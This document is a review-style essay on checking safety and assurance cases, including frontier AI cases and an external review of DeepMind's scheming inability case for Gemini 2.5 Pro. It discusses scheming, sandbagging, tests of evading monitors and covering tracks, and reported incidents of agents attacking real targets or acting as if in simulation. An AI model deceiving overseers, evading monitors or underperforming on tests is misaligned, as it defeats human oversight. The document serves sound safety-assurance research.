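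| Inserted defect | Copies | Caught in at least one of three runs | Caught in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Duplicate identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to a missing element | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Loop of support | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The model also flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%), and its verdict changed between identical requests on 6.2% of them. It flagged graphs with exceptions more often, sometimes because it misread a statement that blocks an argument as one that supports it. An ordinary program made no errors on the same defects and took about a millisecond per graph, compared with 2.8 seconds for the model.

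These results are much better than those of the older models on repeated labels in GSN cases. However, the graphs have only three to ten nodes, and none of the inserted defects is a contradiction. The study is better evidence about false alarms, which occurred even on tiny graphs with no structural defects.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested a reviewing system by inserting contradictions into AI research papers. They used a language model to map each of 257 papers as a network of claims, evidence and methods, much like an assurance case. They then produced 1,164 altered copies, each with one passage rewritten to contradict the original paper. Their system, based on Claude Sonnet 4, reads a paper in three passes. With four reviews per paper, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, but the catch rate fell as the altered passage got further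 from a main claim. That would be worrying in an assurance case, where one false claim near the bottom can remove the support for everything above it.

The same system did far worse on real mistakes. Teo and colleagues tested it on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error. It identified the stated error in 16% of them, or 26% if a similar criticism also counted. Subject matter may explain part of the gap, because most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot. When people examined 50 of the inserted contradictions, they judged that 34% did not flow coherently from the neighbouring sentences.

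This difference greatly affects the value of a clean report. If a checker caught 26% of contradictory cases instead of 70%, and still wrongly flagged 20% of sound ones, a clean report would lower the probability of a contradiction only from 30% to 28%. A developer who relied on the seeded test would think the probability had fallen to 14%.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) also had to guard against inserted text that gave the error away. Their benchmark, *FLAWS*, has 713 pairs, each consisting of a paper and an inserted error that invalidates one of the paper's key claims.

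### A test with unaltered copies

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-designed of these tests. It used 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers, all posted after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Each paper had one unaltered copy and three copies with up to four inserted errors each, 357 in total. The errors ranged from subtle slips to blatant ones, such as an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper.

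The choice of model made a large difference. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with programs that check calculations, did best on those papers, finding 70.6%. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1%, slightly more than Skepthical.

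An overall score can hide a serious weakness. Skepthical found about 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 47% of the citation errors, where a paper misreports one of its sources. No other system found more than 27% of the citation errors. These errors resemble assurance claims whose evidence does not support them. Skepthical did better because it has to open the cited papers. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, could have downloaded them but never did. Likewise, a safety-case checker that can read the evidence may not do so unless its software forces it to.

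Zubeldia and colleagues report a "false-positive rate" below 10% for most systems, but this is the share of flags that were clearly false. The clean-report calculation uses a different rate, the share of sound papers that are flagged. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8% were clearly false. Many of the others identified real defects already in the papers, so an unaltered paper is not necessarily sound. A test on assurance cases would face the same difficulty. Language models did most of the scoring, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

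Two other studies show why the scoring needs care. In *ProReviewer* (2026), one error was inserted into each of 115 papers, and the best system caught 27% of them. It had noted some of the others in its working log but left them out of the final review. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) uses seeded defects to test language models that assess software diagrams. It found that similar overall scores concealed large differences between types of defect. The method assumes that every alteration makes the diagram worse, so a harmless alteration would make a correct judge look wrong.

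### Real contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec

Testing a checker on naturally occurring contradictions avoids artificial wording. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched for them in OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document that states how the company's models should behave, and reported the work in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. For example, one rule forbids a model from changing parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change, and another says that code should normally run. If a user asks a model only to add comments to broken code, the model cannot obey both rules.

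Their tool, VeriSpec, extracts 405 rules and sorts related ones into 32 groups. Claude Opus 5 then looks for conflicts within each group. To report a conflict, the model must describe a situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response satisfies both, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict. Two people checked every report.

| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed |
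|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
| Whole document given to an AI agent | 9 | 0 |
| Grouped rules, no proof required | 221 | 3 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 |

The burden of proof removed most of the false alarms without reducing the number of confirmed conflicts. In many of the rejected reports, the checker had overlooked an exception elsewhere in the document. A checker for GSN cases could make the same mistake by overlooking a context box, which applies to everything beneath it. The results are also evidence against simply giving a model a whole case and asking for contradictions.

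Nobody knows how many contradictions the Model Spec contains, so Xie and colleagues cannot calculate a miss rate. The five confirmed conflicts could be nearly all of them or a small fraction.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield tried this on lists of defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini had written for the HARDENS reactor protection system. If the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ items and share $m$ of them, the estimated total is:

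$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Two lists of 20 and 15 items with 10 in common would give an estimated total of 30. Together they contain 25 different items, so about five would be missing from both. Bloomfield's estimate was about 70 defeaters, but he calls the numbers "not meaningful" and offers them only as a hint of what might work. The formula assumes that the lists are independent. Models with similar training data will tend to find the same defeaters, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

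### An experiment on assurance cases

A convincing experiment would combine the best features of these studies:

1. Companies or regulators supply full-sized cases that have never been public, so the models can't have seen them.
2. Safety engineers review each case thoroughly and record and repair the contradictions they find.
3. Engineers insert one contradiction into half of the cases. Some involve two statements and others three, some are in neighbouring boxes and others in distant branches. A second engineer confirms each one and the background rule it depends on, which settles the right answer in advance.
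4. The researchers assign the cases at random to unaided reviewers, reviewers with a checklist, reviewers with the checker, and the checker alone. All the reviewers get the same amount of time.
5. Scorers who don't know which group wrote a report count a catch only if the report identifies the conflicting statements. They count false alarms separately.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. To measure a catch rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, each group would need about 81 seeded cases:

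$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.1^2} \approx 81$$

Suppose instead that a checker caught 14 out of 20. Its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. With the other figures from the first example, the probability of a contradiction after a clean report would then be between 7% and 22%. Researchers could get more data by seeding several copies of the same case, as Zubeldia and colleagues did with papers, but the results from those copies would not be independent.

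The seeded cases can't show how common contradictions are, because the researchers decide how many to insert. The thorough review in step 2 could provide an estimate, since it would record how many cases contained contradictions before seeding. That estimate would probably be too low, because the engineers would miss some contradictions too.

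## How AI safety cases differ from engineering safety cases

Engineers designed most of the methods described so far to check safety cases for systems such as aircraft, drones and airbags. AI developers and research institutes have borrowed the term "safety case". But a frontier AI model has far more uses than an airbag, and its behaviour is much harder to predict from its design, so some of these checks are much less effective on AI safety cases.

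*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to argue that a model will not cause a given harm. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards, perhaps because it knows too little to help anyone build a weapon. In a control argument, the claim is that safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, prevent the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the claim is that the model could cause the harm but consistently behaves well.

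Inability arguments are the simplest kind, and Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the developer lists capability red lines and gives evidence that the model does not cross them. These arguments get harder to defend as models improve. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. A developer could hardly argue that such a model is incapable of cyberattacks, so the safety case would have to rest on safeguards or the model's trustworthiness.

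Developers also publish long risk reports in prose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Each report must cover the threats considered, the test results, the safeguards and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. For chemical and biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Such an argument would probably require restrictions that users can't easily get around and protection against theft of the model.

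### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues' template is a useful example because it sets out an inability argument in CAE. In shortened form, it looks like this:

- Claim C1.1: Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Argument: decomposition into conventional and novel attacks.
    - Side-claim: Every attack is one or the other.
    - Claim C2.1: The system would not uplift attackers who use conventional methods.
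      - Argument: decomposition by risk model (a type of attacker, method and target).
        - Side-claim: The developer has chosen the right risk models.
        - Claim C3.1: The system cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure.
          - Argument: substitution of test tasks for real attacks.
            - Side-claim: The tasks and score thresholds are adequate.
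            - Claim C7.1: The system did not score higher than a "cybersecurity apprentice" on the tasks.
              - Evidence: test results and an independent review.
            - Side-claim C7.x: The testers drew out the system's full ability.
    - Claim C2.2: The system poses no risk of novel attacks.
      - Evidence: monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline.

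The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system must find a hidden string of text by exploiting a weakness in software. The developer needs to test only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system unable to help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is plausible but not certain, since a model's abilities needn't develop in the same order as a person's. Goemans and colleagues also record eight defeaters, including the possibility that commercial pressure might lead testers to choose tasks on which the system does badly.

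This argument has a small gap. "Uplift" in C3.1 means raising a non-expert to the level of an apprentice or above. If $s$ is the system's score and $a$ the apprentice's, the argument requires $s < a$, but C7.1 establishes only $s \le a$. A system that exactly matched the apprentice would satisfy C7.1 and could still provide uplift. The gap is easy to fix, but a solver-based tool such as Trusta would have produced the counterexample $s = a$ automatically.

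A structural check would find a different defect. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that C2.2 has evidence directly beneath it, with no argument to connect the two. Monitoring and an emergency procedure might show that the developer would respond to a novel attack, but not that there is *no risk* of one. They are also safeguards, so this branch is not really an inability argument.

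### Prose instead of diagrams

The template is unusual in having a diagram. A program can't search a prose risk report for loops or unsupported claims until a person or a language model has turned it into a graph, and mistakes in that conversion can hide defects or add ones that weren't in the report. Anthropic's report of August 2026 is easier to convert because its section on misalignment divides the argument into eight numbered claims, so a program could at least list which claims depend on which.

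People can still find unsupported claims in prose. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from a model automating research. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Language models can read prose too, but the experiment on OpenAI's Model Spec suggests that they should have to prove each conflict they report.

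Redactions also make arguments harder to check. Anthropic (2025) removed text from the public version of its pilot risk report that could help people misuse its models or reveal commercial secrets, but gave METR the full text. A checker with only the public version might flag a claim as unsupported when its support is in the full text, or miss a contradiction in the redacted passages.

### Terms without agreed definitions

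Safety engineers can usually take their definition of a severe accident from an industry standard. AI developers have no such standard, and their definitions of catastrophic harm vary. Feakins and colleagues cite one influential framework that defines it as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Anthropic's scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. An attack that cost a few billion dollars would count as catastrophic under the framework but perhaps not under the scaling policy. In a June policy proposal, however, Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition in line with the California law SB 53.

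"Uplift" is also ambiguous. In the template, it means raising an attacker to a higher level of skill. A model that helped a non-expert launch a hundred times as many simple attacks might provide no uplift in this sense. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller definition should cover the scale and frequency of attacks. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues warn that the word might have a stricter meaning near the top of a case than lower down.

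Solvers and consistency rules work less well here because they treat a word as one symbol wherever it occurs. They become useful again once the author fixes the meanings. Goemans and colleagues, for example, capitalise their technical terms and define them in a table, so a program could find any capitalised term that has no definition. A language model could look for uses that don't fit the definitions, but a person would have to judge what it found.

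### No settled list of hazards

The engineering checks for missing hazards start from a list of hazards. For an airbag, engineers can base this list on the ways it might fail in a car. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that this is intractable for general-purpose models because nobody has defined the conditions in which they are supposed to operate. She proposes that developers describe those conditions in an operational design domain, a concept from work on self-driving cars. A hospital that used a model only to summarise patient notes could then list the hazards of that use.

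Without a settled list, experts have little basis for writing the kind of domain rules CLARISSA needs. ArduCopter's rules could draw on an aviation standard, but frontier AI has no equivalent standard. Goemans and colleagues say that perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases is uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete.

A checker can still compare a safety case with the developer's own list of risks. Anthropic's policy names four thresholds of concern: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Each risk report must cover at least these four, so the checker could flag any that a report leaves out.

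### Evidence from behavioural tests

Much of the evidence in an engineering case concerns parts with known failure rates. Khlaaf notes that hardware methods such as fault tree analysis rely on failures being random, whereas failures in software and AI come from the design. AI developers mostly test how the whole model behaves. If a model fails a task, that is only weak evidence that it can't do it, because the testers may have used poor prompts or tools, or the model may have deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

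Goemans and colleagues suggest further training on examples of successful attempts, which should bring out abilities the first test missed. They also list ways this could fail, such as a foreign government having better examples than the testers.

A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar quotes the company's account of one Mythos 5 incident. The model recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". CLARISSA labels each claim with an environment, but the relevant label here would be the environment the model believed it was in, which testers can't observe directly.

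Logical checks are of little help in inferring real-world behavior from a test result. They can still verify the steps before and after that inference, such as whether a reported score is below the threshold and whether the case uses the same threshold throughout.

Evidence about safeguards is sometimes easier to check, if the checker has access to the records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the filters had been off for the contractor chats for eleven months. A program could have detected this by comparing a claim about the filters with the filter settings, but not by comparing the sentences of a risk report with each other.

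### Models that change

Aircraft designs change too, but a new AI model can replace an old one within months, and nearly all the behavioural evidence then needs repeating. A tool that flags everything a change might affect would flag almost the whole safety case, so it would not help reviewers decide what to check.

Anthropic does not publish a full risk report with each new model, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. A claim about "our models" in an older report might therefore come to cover a model that nobody had tested when the report was written. A program can check for this by comparing the model named in each test report with the models now in service, provided the developer records the exact versions.

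*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) defines a deployment as not just the model but also its prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, because changing any of these may change what an AI agent does. (This is Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool, not the author of the MobSTr thesis.) Huang proposes a ledger that lists each requirement and records which deployment each piece of evidence applies to. A requirement is "established" if the evidence meets a standard set in advance, "addressed but not established" if a suitable method exists but the evidence falls short, and "unaddressed" if no available method can test it.

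Huang tried the ledger on 456 recorded runs in which an AI agent helped simulated customers of a telephone company. The benchmark's own scoring, which looks only at outcomes, failed 231 runs. Huang then added other checks one at a time:

| Checks used | Runs flagged by at least one check |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | 231 |
| Plus 19 written rules about the agent's conduct | 391 |
| Plus a check that the agent's information supports its actions | 401 |
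| Plus a program trained to predict failure | 407 |

The third check resembles a search for contradictions. In one run, the agent looked up a customer's data allowance twice, told the customer that plenty was left, and then sold them more data. The sale broke none of the written rules, but the only reason to make it would have been that the allowance had run out, and the agent had just found that it had not. This check flagged 117 runs, 71 of which the benchmark had counted as successes.

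The other 49 runs may not be sound, because every check could have missed the same problem. Finding no violations of a rule also gives only limited assurance. One rule applied in all 456 runs and the agent never broke it, but the runs came from only 114 different tasks. Huang treats the tasks as the independent units and calculates that the true violation rate could be as high as about 2.6%, with 95% confidence.

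One rule forbade the agent from restoring a phone line once it had seen that the line's contract had ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied. A gate that blocked such tool calls would guarantee compliance, provided that every tool call went through it and it kept the relevant history. The ledger records that guarantee only for the system with the gate, not for the one that produced the 30 violations. Keeping the two systems separate in this way would suit AI safety cases, where a developer might be tempted to cite tests of an earlier model. However, Huang's study doesn't show that the ledger works for catastrophic risks, since a telephone company can write down most of what it wants from an agent.

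### Confidence across seven components

Even if a case has no contradictions, small doubts about its parts can add up. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this by expanding the template's branch on novel attacks with the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it: the developer detects the attack within one day, revises the safety case within another five, and takes the model offline within one more.

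Seven components need a probability. Each subclaim has two, one for how well the evidence supports it and one for a side-claim about that evidence, for example that a test of the emergency procedure was realistic. The seventh is a side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay. If all seven are independent and have the same probability $p$, the product method requires the following for 95% confidence in the whole:

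$$p^7 = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.9927$$

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the seven doubts of $1-p$ instead:

$$1 - 7(1-p) = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - \frac{0.05}{7} \approx 0.9929$$

Either way, each component needs a confidence of about 99.3%, which Barrett and colleagues think would be extremely difficult to achieve. One component is the claim that a company would take a product offline within a day, despite the cost. The fragment is only a small part of a full case, and with a hundred components, each would need about 99.95%.

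The two methods differ more when the doubts are larger. With made-up probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, the product is about 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of zero.

The sum of the doubts is a valid upper limit on the total doubt even without independence, as Huang proves, although Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume it. With 95% confidence in each of the seven components, confidence in the whole could range from 65% to 95%, depending on how the doubts are related. Neither method in its basic form accounts for separate lines of evidence for the same claim, which could also raise confidence. The arithmetic therefore doesn't prove that a strong AI safety case is impossible.

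These calculations also can't replace a consistency check. If an author assigned 99% confidence to each of two contradictory claims, both methods would give about 98% for the pair, although the claims can't both be true. Assurance 2.0 avoids this by requiring the author to establish that the argument is sound before calculating anything.

### Language models as a panel of experts

The formulas need a probability for each component. One established way to estimate it is a Delphi study, in which experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Such studies are slow, and experts are hard to recruit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached for such a study accepted.

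Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They assigned the copies 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and used a setting that made their answers more varied. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. In the final estimate, they gave more weight to panellists whose answers had changed least between rounds, although consistent answers are not necessarily accurate.

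To validate the panel, the researchers gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions were newer than the model's training data, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters: its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This is encouraging, especially since the humans could use more recent information. But the panel gave less extreme probabilities, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without being good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The panel's estimates tended to vary more on questions it got wrong, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.053).

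The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven got between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that a model would scheme and resist the extra training meant to reveal its abilities, got 19%. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, but this shows only that the method is repeatable. The narrow range of the seven higher estimates could mean that those defeaters are about equally serious, or that the panel could not tell them apart.

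Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, provide stronger evidence with newer models. They asked panels of five to predict an AI agent's scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the results of other agents. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points from using the average of the other agents' scores as the prediction. But the panellists were overconfident, and their stated ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time.

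A benchmark score is also easier to check than most probabilities in a safety case, because nobody can rerun history to see how often a company would take a model offline in time. Lorenz and Fritz therefore also compared their panels with human panels, and found agreement on most quantities. One large disagreement, about ransomware, came from an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent after the question was reworded. Such a panel might help a reviewer find unclear claims even if its numbers are unreliable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls this kind of work promising but notes that forecasting benchmarks do not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

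Many safety engineers distrust numerical confidence estimates, whoever supplies them. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

### The dispute over borrowing from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers have taken the name "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. Researchers often justify using safety cases by citing their record in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the methods that produced that record don't carry over to AI.

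Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its risks throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. An AI safety case should likewise cover decisions about training data and model design, and continue until the developer retires the system. They recommend defining hazards consistently, recording them in a hazard log, reducing each one as far as is reasonably practicable, and documenting who accepted the remaining risk. They illustrate this with a GSN case that covers two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction.

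Goemans and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They used earlier templates for autonomous vehicles, but they think the wider literature offers only a basic method that may not transfer well to frontier AI. Models are opaque and can take a vast range of actions, so a case covering all risks throughout a model's life did not seem feasible in 2024. They chose a qualitative standard of "unacceptable" risk because a numerical one would suggest more precision than current tests can deliver. Anthropic similarly says it keeps its requirements flexible because it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will be enough.

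The two sides partly agree about techniques. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods, and formal methods in particular, will probably work poorly for frontier AI. Khlaaf, who comes from safety engineering, rejects hardware methods for AI but recommends broader ones that examine the whole system. They disagree mainly about whether developers should adopt the established process now or build a new one around the tests they already have.

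Feakins and colleagues have the stronger argument on record-keeping, at least for automated checking. A hazard log, defined terms and an explicit argument would give a program something to compare, without requiring a new theory of how models behave. But their GSN example shows the limits of borrowing a notation. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the argument beneath it covers only two hazards. A checker could confirm that the argument includes evidence for both, but not that no other hazards exist.

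## What reviewers found in Google DeepMind's scheming inability case

The best available test of how well engineering review methods transfer to frontier AI is an external review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. Mary Phuong and colleagues published the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined it using Assurance 2.0 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The reviewers were people, so their findings show what defects such a case can have but provide only indirect evidence of which ones software could find.

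### A valid argument

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the developer intended. Phuong and colleagues make an inability argument, which holds that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by pursuing such goals even if it had them. This avoids the harder problem of proving what the model's goals are.

The argument depends on two capabilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and the case sets the bar at "top human-level". Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, together with the ability to act on that knowledge. Here the bar is only "basic". Let $H$ mean that the model can cause severe harm by scheming, $S$ that it has top human-level stealth and $A$ that it has basic situational awareness. The argument is then:

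1. $H \rightarrow (S \wedge A)$: causing severe harm requires both capabilities (premise).
2. $\neg S \vee \neg A$: the model lacks at least one of them (premise).
3. Suppose $H$. Then $S \wedge A$, by 1.
4. This contradicts 2, so $\neg H$.

The argument would pass both tests that a checker needs to run with a solver. The premises are satisfiable on their own, for example by a model that has neither capability and can do no harm. Adding $H$ makes them unsatisfiable, so the conclusion follows. But the proof would be equally valid if $S$ and $A$ stood for abilities unrelated to scheming, so the argument's soundness depends on whether the premises are true.

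Phuong and colleagues cite expert consensus to support the claim that scheming requires situational awareness. To support the claim that it also requires stealth, they compare AI to human employees. They argue that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the best humans to do so. They support the second premise with results from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

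### How the reviewers worked

Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. To avoid groupthink, everyone first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. Two of them then went through the logic, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work. The team also drew its own model of the deployed system, traced ways the system could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

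Reviewers had already raised many of the eventual findings as doubts on their first reading, and those with more experience of AI and safety assurance raised more of them. Much of the later work therefore went into developing these doubts rather than finding new ones.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's confirmation bias. This is a good way to find doubts, but it makes their list of doubts a poor guide to how dangerous the model was. Bloomfield also helped devise Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of that method.

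### Gaps in the written argument

The case does not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind researchers described it as harm that significantly affects humanity and left the exact threshold to society. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues replied that a reviewer cannot assess a property without a definition, and took severe harm to mean a single incident that causes more than a billion dollars of damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness" also lack precise definitions, so two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the model falls below those levels.

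The top claim in the diagram is that "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm", even if it were misaligned. The claim doesn't specify a model or deployment, although the tests covered particular models. The abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". The text is mostly about harm through scheming, but the top claim, taken literally, also covers accidents and misuse by people.

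A solver could detect this last mismatch, but only if the translator noticed it first. Let $H^*$ mean that the model can cause severe harm by any route. The premises about scheming rule out $H$ but not $H^*$, so a solver would return a counterexample in which the model causes harm without scheming. If the translator used one symbol for both kinds of harm, the proof would succeed, but the first premise would then mean that *every* route to severe harm requires stealth and situational awareness, which is much harder to believe.

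DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before the review began. The reviewers understood that the broad wording was deliberate, because human oversight was supposed to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, the scope is consistent, but the case is partly a control argument, so it needs evidence about the oversight as well as the model.

The reviewers also listed departures from good practice in CAE. Argument steps lack side-claims, and evidence sits directly beneath claims with no explanation of why it supports them. For example, the diagram cites the test materials as evidence that the test tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming, but the materials only show what the tasks are. Several defeaters also remain open, with no estimate of the remaining risk or reason for accepting it. These departures from the reviewers' preferred method don't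 show that the case's conclusion is false. However, the missing explanation for the test tasks is more serious than a breach of notation, because the whole second premise depends on it.

### The dispute over "or"

The reviewers objected to the "or" in the second premise and recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks *both* capabilities. The original argument is logically valid, but the reviewers disagree with its first premise because they think either capability might be enough. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could receive the information it needs in its prompt, and a model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight.

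If they are right, the first premise should be weaker, and the second has to be stronger to compensate:

$$H \rightarrow (S \vee A), \qquad \neg S \wedge \neg A \qquad \models \qquad \neg H$$

If the argument kept the old second premise, a model capable only of stealth would satisfy both premises but could still cause harm. Even the repaired version assumes that harm requires at least one of the two capabilities, but the reviewers describe accidents that might require neither.

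The change would also make the case much harder to support. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has each capability despite its test results, and that these chances are independent. DeepMind's second premise fails only if the model has both capabilities, a 1% chance, while the stronger version fails if the model has either one, a 19% chance.

However, independence is doubtful, because a model that deliberately underperformed could do so on both sets of tests, a possibility DeepMind lists for both. If this one cause accounted for all the doubt, the original premise would fail 10% of the time, not 1%. The argument also seems slightly circular. A model needs some awareness of its situation to underperform strategically, so trusting the low situational awareness scores partly assumes what they are meant to show. A search for loops in the diagram would miss this, because nobody wrote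 the assumption down.

### Evidence for the need for stealth and awareness

The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for this evidence and found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. The paper also describes three ways a scheming model could do damage, by sabotaging code, research or decisions, but these don't show that ordinary oversight is enough to stop a person.

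Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues then offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents required access to a powerful system and a failure of the usual controls, but not exceptional stealth.

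CrowdStrike contradicts the claim as written, but Knight Capital doesn't quite, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold. DeepMind could reply that the claim was about sabotage and that both incidents were accidents. That would narrow the claim but not fully defend it, because if a harmful change can pass review by mistake, a saboteur might be able to submit a similar one and call it a mistake. The reviewers also mention the bank Société Générale, where a trader hid unauthorised trades. This case is closer to scheming, but the trader did use concealment, so the question is how much stealth was necessary.

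The support for expert consensus was also weak. The case cites two works for the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness. One, by Ajeya Cotra, describes a model that deceives its overseers by reasoning about its training. The reviewers accept that this supports the claim that deliberate scheming needs some awareness, but it doesn't establish how much. The other, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, discusses deception but also failures that need no situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its training rewards it. DeepMind's paper mentions the point about deception but omits these other failures.

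### Evidence from the tests

The reviewers applied the Assurance 2.0 test for evidence, using grades expressed in words. They judged that the task results moderately confirm that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth and awareness the tasks measure, but only weakly confirm the claims that matter to the safety case, which are about what the model could do in deployment.

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the evidence. In one, the model has to cover its tracks after a forbidden action, and in the other, it has to phrase prohibited content so that an automatic monitor misses it. A model without much stealth would probably do poorly on both. A third test requires a long strategy, so a model could fail it through bad planning. The other two provide less evidence about stealth. In the test of sabotaging decisions, models swayed people's choices 35% to 56% of the time without detection,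 which gives little reassurance about human oversight.

The reviewers count only about three distinct tests among the eleven for situational awareness, because nine of them require the model to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. Most of the eleven also take place in a single session, whereas a deployed model might learn about its surroundings gradually from stored notes, tool outputs and its instructions.

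This last point is probably the reviewers' most important objection. They divided the deployed system into eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and found that DeepMind's tests mainly examined one, the language model. The other components might supply what the model lacks. In one of their scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent access to production settings. The agent submits a change that passes the automatic checks, a human reviewer approves it, and the new settings later cause a large cloud outage. The agent could cause this outage without stealth or situational awareness, though both would help it do so deliberately. The reviewers judged the scenario moderately plausible but did not measure its probability.

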